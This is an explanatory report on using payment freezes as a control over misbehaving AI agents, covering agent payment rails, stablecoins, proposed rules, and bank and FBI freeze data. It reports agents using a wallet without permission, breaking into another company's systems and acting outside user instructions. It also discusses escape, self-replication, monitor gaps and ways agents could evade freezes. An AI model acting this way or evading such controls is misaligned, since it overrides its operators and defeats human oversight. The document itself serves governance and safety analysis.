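# Payment freezes as an off switch for misbehaving AI agents

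## Background: how AI agents pay and what a freeze does

A payment freeze is an order or a technical step that stops funds from moving. Banks freeze accounts they suspect of holding stolen money, governments order freezes against people and companies under sanctions, and the companies behind some cryptocurrencies can freeze their own tokens. Some writers have proposed using freezes as an off switch for artificial intelligence. If an AI system is doing harm and no one can turn it off directly, cutting off its money might stop it. Hardly anyone has tried this yet, so the evidence on how well it would work comes mostly from freezes against thieves, fraudsters, protesters and sanctioned parties.

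An AI agent takes actions over many steps, including payments, without a person approving each one. Its operator is the person or company that runs it, and its accounts are usually in the operator's name. An agent misbehaves when it does harm or acts outside its instructions, whether because of an error, because a person misuses it, or because it pursues its own aims. Its money moves over a payment rail, a system such as bank transfers, a card network or a blockchain. How much a freeze can do depends on the rail and on how the agent got the money.

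### Four ways an agent holds money

Software cannot open a bank account on its own. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists the obstacles as account opening, identity and money-laundering checks, permissions, and deciding who is liable. So an agent that pays by bank transfer uses an account in its operator's name. The bank may not have agreed to this. *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026) reported that Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were among the banks hurrying to contain the risk. Freezing the operator's account stops the operator's own payments as well as the agent's.

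An operator can also give the agent a card number or a card token, a substitute number that the bank can limit or cancel separately from the real one. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, reports that Mastercard's Agent Pay lets consumers' agents pay shops and government services, including for parking tickets. Roberts also describes a Mastercard demonstration in which the maker of a granola bar gives an agent a $400 budget to build and run an advertising campaign. In these arrangements, the agent has permission to spend someone else's money but holds none itself.

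The other two ways use a blockchain and usually a stablecoin, which is a token meant to hold the value of a currency, most often the dollar. The largest stablecoins are USDT, issued by Tether, and USDC, issued by Circle. A blockchain wallet is essentially a secret key that signs payments, so how a freeze works depends on who keeps the key. Often a company keeps it and signs payments at the agent's request. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that platforms of this kind ordinarily top up all their customers' agents from a single treasury. This complicates a freeze from outside the company, because the treasury can still fund another wallet after one agent's wallet is blocked, but blocking the treasury cuts off every customer's agent.

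In self-custody, the agent holds the key, and no company can refuse to sign. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) describes this as the typical arrangement for autonomous agents on blockchains. These agents can swap tokens or lend money without anyone's approval, though most come with preset spending limits. The key may control stablecoins, which their issuer can still block, or bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer. Wu cites a Bitcoin Policy Institute experiment that gave 36 language models open-ended decisions about money across 9,000 scenarios. Their answers favoured stablecoins for payments (53%) and bitcoin as a long-term store of value (79%). These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that an agent left to itself might save in the form of money that is hardest to freeze.

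### One purchase on two rails

Suppose an agent needs an hour of computing, and a cloud company sells it for $2.

If the agent pays by card, it enters the card details at the seller's checkout. The seller passes them to its own bank, usually through a payment processor, and the bank sends a request over the card network to the card issuer, the bank that gave out the card. The card issuer checks the card's status, the available money or credit, and any signs of fraud, then approves or declines the payment within seconds. If the payment is approved, the seller starts the machine. Card settlement commonly takes another one to three business days, according to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), which also gives the payment processor Stripe's standard US online rate as 2.9% plus 30 cents. That fee is about 36 cents on the $2 hour, but on a ten-cent purchase it would be three times the price, which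 is the main reason agent developers turned to stablecoins for small payments.

The stablecoin version usually runs on x402, an open protocol named after a long-unused web status code, 402, "Payment Required". *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes the steps. The agent requests the hour of computing, and the seller's server returns the 402 code with a price and an address to pay. The agent resends the request with a signed authorisation to move $2 of USDC. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the network fee. The USDC contract, the program that records how much each address holds, then moves the $2 from the agent's address to the seller's. The seller may later turn its USDC into dollars at an exchange point, a business that converts between cryptocurrency and ordinary money.

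The card issuer has to approve the card payment before it can go ahead, but no one has to approve the stablecoin payment. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain investigations firm TRM Labs, observes that a confirmation step, a hold or a review queue has "nowhere to sit" when an agent signs and a facilitator broadcasts. Circle does not review the purchase. It can block the payment only if it has already blacklisted the agent's address in the token's code, which stops the address from moving USDC. A facilitator could decline to pass the payment on, but there are others. Ling and colleagues counted 30 on Base, a blockchain that the US exchange Coinbase incubated. An agent with its own key can also skip facilitators by sending USDC directly and paying the network fee.

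### Declining, freezing, reversing and seizing

People often use "freeze" loosely for four different steps that restrict a person's access to their money, and each step stops different things.

Declining a payment means refusing it before it goes through. The rest of the balance stays usable, so an agent can try a smaller amount, another seller or another card. A freeze blocks every payment out of an account or address until someone lifts it, but the owner still owns the money. Reversing a payment means pulling back money that has already reached the recipient. One way to do this on cards is a chargeback, a forced refund that the card issuer claims from the seller's bank after a dispute. Seizing funds means taking them from the holder and giving them to someone else, usually the state, under a legal order.

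| Where the money is | Decline | Freeze | Reverse | Seize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | The bank | The bank, on its own decision or an authority's order | Sometimes, depending on the type of transfer and whether the recipient still has the money | With a legal order |
| Card | The card issuer, at each purchase | The card issuer blocks the card; the account behind it needs a freeze of its own | By refund or chargeback | Only from the account behind the card |
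| Stablecoin, company-run wallet | The wallet company | The wallet company or the issuer | Only if the recipient sends the money back | With a legal order to the wallet company |
| Stablecoin, self-custody | The seller or a facilitator | The issuer | Only if the recipient sends the money back | With the key, or sometimes the issuer's help |
| Bitcoin or ether, self-custody | The seller | No one | Only if the recipient sends the money back | Only with the key |

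Sellers can refuse a payment on any rail. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) summarises a June 2026 discussion whose participants expected merchants to decide which agents may buy.

Stablecoins, in the middle of the table, run on blockchains that no one controls, but their issuers can freeze them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), an academic survey, states that in a decentralised setting no party can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse its transactions, and that blockchain payments are final by design. It also states that the issuers Circle and Tether can and do freeze tokens when sanctions require it. A freeze stops only money that has not yet left the blocked address.

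### Payment standards for agents, and how much agents spend

Companies have put forward four main standards to make buying easier for agents. Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025, and a foundation with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google, took it over in July 2026. Google's AP2 gives sellers a way to verify that a user authorised what an agent is buying. ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, lets a user complete a purchase inside a conversation with an AI assistant. MPP, from Stripe and the payments company Tempo, handles payments between machines. According to Dune, a data vendor, MPP lets an agent authorise a spending limit once and then pay in small amounts up to that limit. None of the four is a form of money. Mastercard's head of product, Jorn Lambert, told Roberts that x402 can carry a credit card, debit card or stablecoin payment, whichever the two sides agree on. The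 power to freeze payments therefore stays with the banks, card issuers and token issuers.

The most quoted figures on use come from x402, because its payments leave a public record. That record doesn't include what agents spend through bank accounts and ordinary card payments. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025, and that more than 87% of them were for less than ten cents. MPP is far smaller, with about $25,000 across roughly 115,000 transactions in the first weeks after its launch in March 2026, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*.

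There are good reasons to distrust the large number. It is cumulative, so it cannot show a decline, and the presentation that opened the June roundtable said x402 volumes had "materially tapered off". It is also cheap to inflate. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days to June 2026. They classed 21% as fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop, and another 64% as transfers within clusters of linked wallets. They could trace only about $188,000 to services they could name. They calculate that anyone could have reproduced the whole count for about $356,000 in network fees, which the facilitators would have paid.

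Dollar totals vary just as widely with the definition. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, by a16z crypto, an investor in the field, compares a reported $24 million in agent payments over 30 days with an estimate of roughly $3 million for the same period. Bitquery, another data vendor, counted every USDC payment that used the same kind of signed authorisation in August 2026 and found a total of $2.59 billion. But 90% of that value moved on the Arbitrum blockchain in under 2% of the payments, a pattern Bitquery associates with people and exchanges moving large sums.

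Hodge made the most direct attempt to separate agents from ordinary scripts. Hodge started with $52.7 million in x402 payments made on three blockchains since May 2025, then removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like spending by agents. The method counts an agent that repeatedly pays one service the same price as a script, so it may underestimate agents' spending. Even so, agents' visible spending on public blockchains is small, and Hodge puts it at about $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026.

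Which currency is used and how soon new wallets start paying matter more for freezes than the totals in these data. USDC accounts for 99.6% of the value Hodge examined, so a single company, Circle, could block nearly all the money now moving over x402. Developers used USDC because it was convenient and they had no reason to fear a freeze, but an operator who expected one could pick a different asset. In late 2025, the median new wallet made no payment until 73 days after someone first put money in it. By the third quarter of 2026, that wait had dropped to 18 minutes, according to the Chainalysis figures that Grigera Naón reported. Making one payment is very different from emptying a wallet, but the drop hints that the exit time, meaning the time a holder needs to move funds beyond the reach of a freeze, could be short.

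### Three cases

Whether a freeze is useful depends heavily on who, if anyone, stands behind the agent.

The mildest case is an agent whose operator is known and wants it stopped. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports one example. On June 26, 2026, an internal OpenAI research model that was updating a cryptocurrency trading app needed tokens to pay fees on Sepolia, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain. It failed to get free tokens and used a funded wallet without permission. The tokens had little real-world value. OpenAI ran the model, so it had more direct ways to stop it than a freeze. Freezing OpenAI's own accounts would have achieved nothing, because the agent was spending from a wallet it had no right to use. Agents with access to US bank accounts probably also fit this case. According to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's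 *Unvetted AI Agents Are Accessing US Bank Accounts* (2026), some of them attempted actions that appeared to be independent of the user's instructions. In those cases, the bank at least knows whose account it is.

Stopping an agent with a payment freeze is harder when the operator is hostile or in hiding, because the operator can refill the agent's wallet, open new ones and move money before the freeze. Wu writes that agents from anonymous developers, running on decentralised infrastructure, are already emerging. Public registries let people declare that they own an agent's address, but Hodge found that most do not and that the declarations are unverified. This is evidence of hidden operators more than of hostile ones, since an anonymous developer may simply value privacy.

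Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that no operator controls any longer. They describe two ways one could arise: someone deploys an agent designed to persist, or an agent built for ordinary work escapes its confines and copies itself elsewhere. They treat this as a future danger, and in August 2026 they judged that agents could not yet fully replicate onto outside computers. The tests they cite, by Black and colleagues, found that models could manage many of the component tasks, such as setting up rented cloud servers, but struggled especially with identity verification. Those tests date from 2025, so they are a weak guide to what current models can do.

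The identity checks that hindered those models resemble the ones banks run before opening an account, so an agent acting on its own would probably keep its money in self-custody. It might also keep using a card or wallet its operator had set up. A card works until someone blocks it, and a wallet with money in it keeps working after the operator loses control of the agent.

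## The argument for cutting off money, and the conditions it must meet

Denton argues in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* that access to payments may become one of the most effective controls people have over AI agents already in use. Agents can run across many cloud services and countries, so there is often no single machine to unplug, and some may resist attempts to shut them down. The post appeared in September 2025 on Bank Underground, a blog where Bank of England staff publish their own views.

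AI companies face the same problem. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that they are experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources agents need. Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, blocks the credentials an agent relies on. Denton applies the same idea to money. In principle, banks and payment companies could cut off an agent's money even if its operator had disappeared or refused to help.

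### Denton's case

The argument starts from the idea that money makes an agent more capable. Denton borrows the term "unhobbling" from the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who uses it for improvements that make a trained model more capable without much extra computing power. Giving a model a web browser is one example, and giving it money is another. An agent with money can hire people for tasks it can't do, buy computing power to copy itself, or advertise on social media to influence opinion. Denton cites an early case of hiring from 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 got a worker on the site Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots.

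The next premise is that payments are easier to control than most of what an agent does. Governments can regulate the advanced chips used to train AI because chips are easy to detect and count, sellers can refuse to supply them, and only a few companies make them. Denton sees the same features in payments, since every payment has an amount and most pass through a few banks, card networks and messaging systems that can detect and block them.

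Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, study how governments use economic networks to coerce each other. They call the ability to watch what flows through a network's hubs the panopticon effect, and the ability to cut someone off from the network the chokepoint effect. They found that a hub gives a government power only if the government has legal authority over the hub and suitable institutions at home. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies had both abilities. On the internet, the United States could get information from the hubs but had no institutions that would let it demand that they cut off other states. So the concentration of payments in a few companies doesn't by itself mean that anyone can order those companies to stop an agent.

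People can also take away access to payments and later restore it, which Denton calls "reversible unhobbling". If fears about agents prove overstated, regulators can relax the rules. Denton concludes that withdrawing access to systems such as Visa, Stripe and SWIFT (the messaging network behind most international bank transfers) could serve as a "kill switch", because AI systems without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale". Denton limits this claim to today's economy and cites no test of it.

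Reversibility is valuable when a freeze was a mistake, but it helps less against an agent that is working to escape control. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates containing a dangerous AI system from neutralising it, and warns that lifting containment too early returns everyone to where they started. The warning is about catastrophes, but it also applies to payment freezes, because lifting a freeze gives the agent its full balance back. Someone has to fix or remove the agent before the freeze is lifted.

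### Denton's proposed rules

Denton suggests a two-tier financial system that leaves people's own payments alone and puts limits on those of agents. It could include five kinds of rule:

- Operators would have to register wallets that agents control.
- Payment companies would manage more closely the software interfaces that agents connect through.
- Agents' wallets would have caps on the value or volume of payments, or limits on what the money could buy.
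- Payment systems would flag unusual payments by agents and escalate them.
- Authorities would have powers, arranged in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations.

Denton leaves open who would enforce this. A central bank might hold the emergency powers where financial stability was at risk, and consumer regulators might oversee the register. Alternatively, a new authority could handle everything.

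On payments by AI agents, British authorities have so far concentrated on consent and liability rather than on freezes. In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) raised the possibility of kill switches for financial markets, which would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. On payments, Breeden asked how users give agents their consent, how to settle disputes, and who is liable for mistakes and fraud. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom consultation on modernisation of payments regulation* (2026) describes a Treasury consultation on similar questions of consent, authentication and liability.

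Those questions suit an agent that spends its user's money badly. In a mild example from Denton, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without first asking the journalist using it. Better consent rules could prevent that, but they would do little about an agent that has its own money and no one in charge of it.

### What cryptocurrency changes

Denton accepts that agents could hold cryptocurrency and make payments that banks can't block, but gives two reasons why this may not matter much. First, most meaningful economic activity, such as hiring and procurement, still involves the regulated financial system, so an agent would eventually need somewhere to exchange its cryptocurrency for conventional money. Second, even decentralised networks tend to concentrate around a few large players, such as exchanges and stablecoin issuers, which could also become chokepoints. Denton adds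 that cryptocurrency's potential for decentralisation "should not be dismissed".

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, are much more worried. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds cryptocurrency and pays it out according to fixed rules. Their main example is an agent whose operator tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, and which does so by launching a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. They argue that four properties of cryptocurrency would make this hard to stop:

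- Sovereignty: no bank or government stands between the agent and its money.
- Immutability: no one can reverse a payment or, in most cases, delete a smart contract, so the scheme could keep attracting victims after the agent itself had stopped.
- Pseudonymity: the addresses are public but the names behind them are not, so investigators may struggle to find out who runs the scheme, or even whether an AI runs it.
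- Trustless transactions: a smart contract pays automatically when its conditions are met, so people can work for the agent without having to trust it.

Marino and Juels also concede that each of these properties has gaps. The original version of their paper said that blockchain accounts "can never be frozen", while the revised version says only that they generally cannot. They acknowledge that the issuers of USDC and USDT can freeze funds, that companies holding customers' keys can refuse to act, and that exchange points can check identities and halt suspicious transactions. Investigators can use the public record of payments to work out who owns an address. Some smart contracts have built-in "escape hatches", and Ethereum's record has been rolled back at least once.

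An agent might get around some of these controls by using exchanges with weak identity checks or by using mixers, which hide where cryptocurrency came from. Marino and Juels also point out that stablecoins are increasingly replacing ordinary money in payments, which reduces the need for exchange points.

The two arguments differ on this last point. Both papers treat exchange points as places where someone can exert control, but Denton expects agents to need them. An agent that earns USDC and spends it on computing never needs dollars. The company selling the computing may want dollars, but by the time it exchanges the USDC for them, the agent already has what it paid for. The stablecoin issuer then matters far more than the exchange, and an agent that can buy what it needs with bitcoin or ether avoids the issuer as well.

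Marino and Juels call for research into defences such as spending limits, mandatory second signatures on payments, kill switches inside smart contracts, and software that recognises agents by their payment patterns. Stablecoin issuers could also require proof of human approval, such as a biometric check, before an unusual payment goes through. Many of these safeguards would have to be in place before the agent got access to cryptocurrency.

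### Six conditions for a freeze to work

A freeze can stop an agent only if six conditions are met. The table applies them to the pyramid scheme, assuming the agent keeps at least some of its money in USDC.

| Condition | What has to happen | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices that the scheme is a fraud | It looks like ordinary trading |
| Attribution | Someone links the scheme to the addresses the agent pays from | The agent uses new addresses for its spending |
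| Authority | Someone with the power to freeze those addresses decides to do it | The issuer waits for a court order |
| Execution | The issuer blocks the addresses while the money is still there | The agent has already swapped its USDC for ether |
| Coverage | The blocked addresses hold enough of the agent's money | The agent keeps most of its savings in bitcoin |
| Need | The agent can't continue without the money | Someone else pays for its computing |

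Since all six have to hold, the chance that a freeze works is the product of six probabilities:

P(freeze stops the agent) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Here p₁ is the probability of detection, p₂ is the probability of attribution given detection, and so on down the table. Each probability covers only the cases that met every earlier condition.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. If each of the six conditions holds 80% of the time, the freeze works about 26% of the time, because 0.8⁶ is about 0.26. For the freeze to work 90% of the time, each condition would have to hold more than 98% of the time. The freeze also can't work more often than its weakest condition holds. If the agent needs its money in only 20% of cases, the freeze can't stop it in more than 20% of cases, however good the detection or fast the issuer.

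The probabilities also vary between agents, and an average doesn't show this. Suppose half of misbehaving agents have a known, cooperative operator, and each condition holds 95% of the time for them. The other half have hidden operators, and each condition holds 65% of the time for them. Each condition still holds 80% of the time on average, but freezes would stop about 74% of the agents with known operators and only 8% of those with hidden ones.

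The 8% is the more important number. A known operator who wants to stop an agent can usually turn it off. A freeze matters most when turning it off has failed or was never possible, and then the agent is likely to be harder to trace and its money harder to reach. An estimate of how well freezes work as a backup should therefore count only the cases where the direct controls have failed.

Detection has been similarly uneven in tests. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its automated monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of them every time and missed 20 every time, so repeating the check would help with some attacks and do nothing for many others. Anthropic was also monitoring its own model, whereas a bank or stablecoin issuer would mostly see payments, which could look normal even if the agent used what it bought to do harm.

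Attribution may be easier than it sounds in one respect, because an issuer freezing the money behind a fraud has to know which addresses are involved, but not whether a person or an AI controls them. Denton's special rules for agents do depend on telling people and AIs apart, which is harder on a blockchain.

Several of Denton's proposals would make some of these conditions easier to meet. Flagging unusual payments would help with detection, a wallet register would help with attribution, and powers arranged in advance would settle who has authority. But an operator with something to hide has little reason to register a wallet, and none of the proposals would make an agent more dependent on money.

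### The freeze has to beat the exit time

Execution depends on speed, because the freeze has to take effect before the money is gone:

detection time + attribution time + decision time + execution time < exit time

Both times start when the misbehaviour starts, and the exit time ends when the money is out of reach. A thief often moves the money right after the theft, which leaves very little time to freeze it. An agent that doesn't expect a freeze may not move its money for weeks, which gives investigators much longer. An agent or operator that does expect one may have moved the money before doing anything wrong, in which case even an immediate freeze is too late.

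OpenAI's rules for its own agents illustrate how long a decision can take. After a group of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI overhauled its response procedures. According to Axios, an AI monitor now alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI runs these agents itself, so it doesn't have to find out whose they are or ask another company to act. Even so, an agent that was free to move money could empty a wallet well within those 30 minutes.

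The same case shows how much early detection helps. OpenAI told Axios that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But that monitoring relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, which outsiders such as banks usually can't see.

Automatic freezes would take effect without waiting for someone to decide. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt stock trading during a crash, for AI systems that get out of control by accident. They act quickly and are easy to reset. For an AI system that deliberately resists control, Gruetzemacher prefers measures that officials authorise one step at a time and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. By that logic, an automatic freeze would suit an agent that is overspending because of a bug, but a hostile agent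 would need a freeze that someone was prepared to maintain. Automatic freezes would also affect more innocent people.

The other approach is to lengthen the exit time, as Denton's caps would. An agent with $10,000 in a wallet can normally move it all in one payment. With a cap of $500 a day, moving it would take 20 days. But the cap must be part of the wallet or account from the beginning, and the agent must have no way to remove it.

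### Off switch or brake

An off switch stops an agent, while a brake only slows its actions or makes them more expensive. Most of the argument supports a brake, although Denton uses the term "kill switch".

If money adds to what an agent can do, taking it away removes only those added abilities. The agent can still do whatever it could do without paying, such as writing messages, running code on computers it already has access to, or breaking into other systems. Denton also writes that enforcement "need not be perfect" as long as it creates enough friction. That is a good standard for slowing an agent down, but a freeze meant to stop an agent may not stop anything if it leaves the agent 20% of its money.

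The claim that agents can't act at a meaningful scale without financial access comes closest to supporting an off switch. But the claim is far from certain, and even if it is true, agents could still do harm on a smaller scale. Gruetzemacher lists five things an out-of-control AI system would depend on to operate around the world: data centres, networks, power, production and robots. The list doesn't include money, which can buy access to some of these things, but an agent doesn't have to pay for computing that it has stolen or that its operator provides. A freeze would work as a true off switch if the agent had to keep paying for its own servers and had no other way to run.

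Some proposals would cut off computing power directly. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with valid authorisation. According to Axios, versions of this technology already exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. A chip lock would stop any agent running on the locked chips, however much money it had.

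A brake is easier to achieve than an off switch because a partial freeze can still slow the agent. Suppose an agent splits its money equally between ten wallets and a freeze blocks six of them. The freeze has failed as an off switch, since the agent can keep spending from the other four, but it has cut the agent's budget by 60%. If the agent then has to pay a 20% fee to hide the rest, it has about a third of its original money left to spend. That loss would limit an agent that needs to rent thousands of servers, but it might not affect one that needs a single cheap server.

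Caps and registration apply to every agent all the time, so they can also slow an agent that no one has identified as dangerous, without anyone having to make a quick decision. But they slow down well-behaved agents too, and they have no effect on an agent whose wallet is outside the system that enforces them.

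## Freezing bank accounts and blocking cards

Bank accounts and cards are issued in a customer's name, and the bank or card issuer can stop a payment without finding the computer an agent runs on. Banks and card issuers have frozen accounts and blocked cards to stop fraud for decades, so there are figures on how often this works. Most of the figures come from cases where a person stole money and the victim noticed, which gives a bank more information to start with than it would have with many agents.

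### Holds, court orders and recalls

The quickest freeze is an internal hold, which a bank places on its own initiative. Monitoring software compares each payment with the customer's past behaviour and known fraud patterns. If a payment looks suspicious, the bank delays or declines it and may restrict the whole account. Staff then ask the customer what the payment was for. Depending on the answer, they lift the restriction, keep it while they investigate, or close the account. The customer's contract usually gives the bank this power, and the bank doesn't have to show that anyone has committed a crime.

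This procedure suits an agent that is acting against its operator's wishes, because the operator can confirm that something is wrong. But an operator who wants the agent to continue will tell the bank that the payment was genuine, and the bank must then decide whether to believe a customer who has passed its identity checks.

Banks also report suspicious activity to the authorities, but a report doesn't by itself stop any money from moving. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects these reports, received 4.8 million of them from US banks and other financial firms in fiscal 2025, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

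A court freeze takes longer, but the bank has to obey it. In England and Wales, police who suspect that an account holds the proceeds of crime, or money meant for a crime, can apply to a magistrates' court for an account freezing order without warning the account holder. If the court agrees, the police serve the order on the bank, which must block withdrawals and payments. The order can last up to two years, and the holder can ask the court to lift it or to release money for living expenses. Governments can sometimes freeze accounts without going to court first, as they do under sanctions law and as Canada did in 2022.

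To get an order, investigators need to know which accounts to freeze. US investigators can ask FinCEN to send a suspect's name to thousands of financial institutions, which then search their records for matching accounts and transactions. In fiscal 2025 FinCEN handled 1,065 such requests covering 6,883 suspects, and the institutions returned 64,259 matches, or about nine per suspect. A request would be a quick way to find an agent operator's other accounts, but someone must first identify the operator because the search requires a name.

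Once money has left an account, the sender's bank has to ask for it back. After the customer reports the fraud, the bank sends a recall message to the recipient's bank, often with a letter of indemnity promising to cover that bank's losses if the recall turns out to be a mistake. If the money is still there, the recipient's bank can hold it while deciding whether to return it. Returning it may require the recipient's consent or a court order. Under US law, a sender generally can't cancel a wire transfer after the recipient's bank has accepted it unless that bank agrees.

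Payment recalls are meant for fraud and mistakes, so they could help if an agent stole money or sent it to the wrong place. They would do little if an agent had bought server time from an honest company, which has earned the money and has no reason to give it back.

### The FBI's recovery figures

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where victims report online fraud, has had a Recovery Asset Team since 2018 to help banks freeze stolen money quickly. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* sets out the steps for transfers within the United States. A victim files a complaint with the details of the transfer. If the case meets the team's criteria, the team sends those details to a contact at the recipient's bank and asks the bank to freeze the account. The bank decides whether to do so and replies, and the team informs the local FBI office.

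In 2025 the team handled 3,900 cases in which thieves tried to take $1.16 billion. Banks froze $679 million of that, or 58%, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). The FBI's *2024 IC3 Report* gives a higher rate for 2024.

| | Cases | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, sent within the US | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| 2025, sent abroad | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
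| 2025, total | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |
| 2024, total | 3,020 | $848 million | $562 million | 66% |

Attempted theft through transfers abroad is the FBI's total minus its domestic figure. The success rate is a share of the money, so a few large cases can change it a lot.

Banks froze more money in 2025 than in 2024, but thieves attempted to take much more, so the success rate fell. A change in the type of fraud may explain part of the drop. The team used to deal mostly with business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a supplier or colleague and asks for a transfer. In 2025 it saw more account takeovers, in which the thief gets into the victim's own account. The FBI reports that one takeover can involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts at several banks. Each account needs its own freeze. An agent with access to a bank account could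 split its money the same way.

The team also sees only a small part of all fraud. Victims reported $13.7 billion in losses from online fraud in 2024. The $848 million in the team's cases was equal to about 6% of that total, and the frozen money to about 4%. Many of the other losses were in cryptocurrency, where there may be no recipient bank to call.

Freezing money is also easier than returning it. FinCEN runs a similar programme for money that victims have sent abroad, and its cases overlap with the FBI's. In fiscal 2025, victims reported $362.6 million to it. Foreign authorities and banks froze $182.2 million (about 50%), and $95.5 million (about 26%) went back to victims. The frozen share is more relevant to stopping an agent, because the agent can't spend frozen money even if the victim never gets it back.

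### How much speed matters

FinCEN (2026) says it is most likely to recover a transfer if someone reports it to law enforcement within 72 hours. Law enforcement has to refer the complaint to FinCEN, which then contacts its counterpart in the other country and encourages it to stop the money.

Two cases from 2024 show why 72 hours is only a rough guide. In March, home buyers in Colorado wired $956,342 to a fraudster posing as their estate agent. They realised two days later, and the FBI's team still got $955,060 stopped and returned. In the other case, a victim sent $6.66 million to a US bank account, and the thieves wired part of it to Spain and China as soon as it arrived. The bank froze the remaining $5.1 million, but even a report within the hour might have been too late to stop the transfers abroad.

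Who makes the request can matter too. In August 2025, home buyers sent more than $449,000 to someone impersonating their lawyers. They told their own bank, and their real lawyers tried but failed to reach the recipient's bank. When the FBI's team asked, the recipient's bank confirmed that the full amount was still in the account and on hold.

All these cases began with a victim who knew that money was missing and which account it had gone to. In terms of the six conditions for a freeze, someone had already done the detection and most of the attribution. The 58% is therefore evidence about authority and execution, but not about how often a bank would notice a misbehaving agent. If an agent used its operator's money to rent servers for a cyberattack, nobody would be missing any money, so nobody would call the bank.

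### Instant payments

Instant payments leave much less time for a recall. Under an EU regulation from 2024, banks in the euro area have had to accept instant transfers in euros since January 2025 and let customers send them since October 2025. The money must reach the recipient within ten seconds, at any time of day. Most banks in EU countries outside the euro have until 2027.

The regulation also moves some checks to before the payment. The sender's bank must check whether the name the sender entered matches the name on the recipient's account, and warn the sender if it doesn't. For EU sanctions, banks check their customers against the list at least once a day instead of screening each instant payment. Customers can also set a maximum for their instant payments, so an operator could put a low limit on an account an agent uses.

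US law doesn't require banks to offer instant payments. Banks can choose to join FedNow, which the Federal Reserve launched in 2023, or RTP, an older network run by a company that large banks own. Payments on both are final. A sender's bank can ask for money back, but the recipient's bank doesn't have to return it. On FedNow, a receiving bank with good reason to suspect a payment can take more time before making the money available.

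At ten seconds per transfer, money could in principle pass through six accounts in a minute, each at a different bank. The FBI's team already asks for freezes on what it calls the "second hop", the account that the money went to next, but it has to identify that account first. With instant payments, a bank has to rely mainly on refusing or delaying suspicious payments before they go out. Freezing the agent's own account still works as well as before, as long as the money is still there.

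### Who can refuse a card payment

Companies can refuse any card purchase. Suppose again that an agent buys a $2 hour of computing by card. Its request passes through four companies, and any of them can decline it.

| Who | What they can check | What a refusal stops |
|---|---|---|
| The seller | Whether the buyer is a bot or an approved agent | Purchases from that seller |
| The seller's bank or payment processor | Signs of fraud, and whether the seller is in good standing | That payment, or all payments to that seller |
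| The card network | Whether the card token is active | Payments with that token |
| The card issuer | The card's status, its limits, the available money and past spending | That payment, or everything on the card |

The card issuer normally makes the final decision to approve or refuse a payment. It responds within seconds (Visa, 2026), much faster than a payment can be recalled, and a refusal comes before the seller has provided anything.

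Another advantage of credit cards over bank accounts is that the agent has a credit limit and no balance, so it has no money to move out of reach before the block. It could still quickly buy things to use later, such as gift cards, prepaid computing or cryptocurrency, but a low credit limit would restrict that.

Card issuers have trouble spotting a misbehaving agent because they see only the seller, the amount and some data about the buyer. A two-dollar charge for an hour of computing looks the same whether the agent is testing a website or attacking one.

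### Card tokens for agents

Visa and Mastercard have begun identifying agents and giving them their own card tokens. The network translates a token back into the card number when a payment comes in, so the card issuer can block the agent's token without blocking the cardholder's own purchases.

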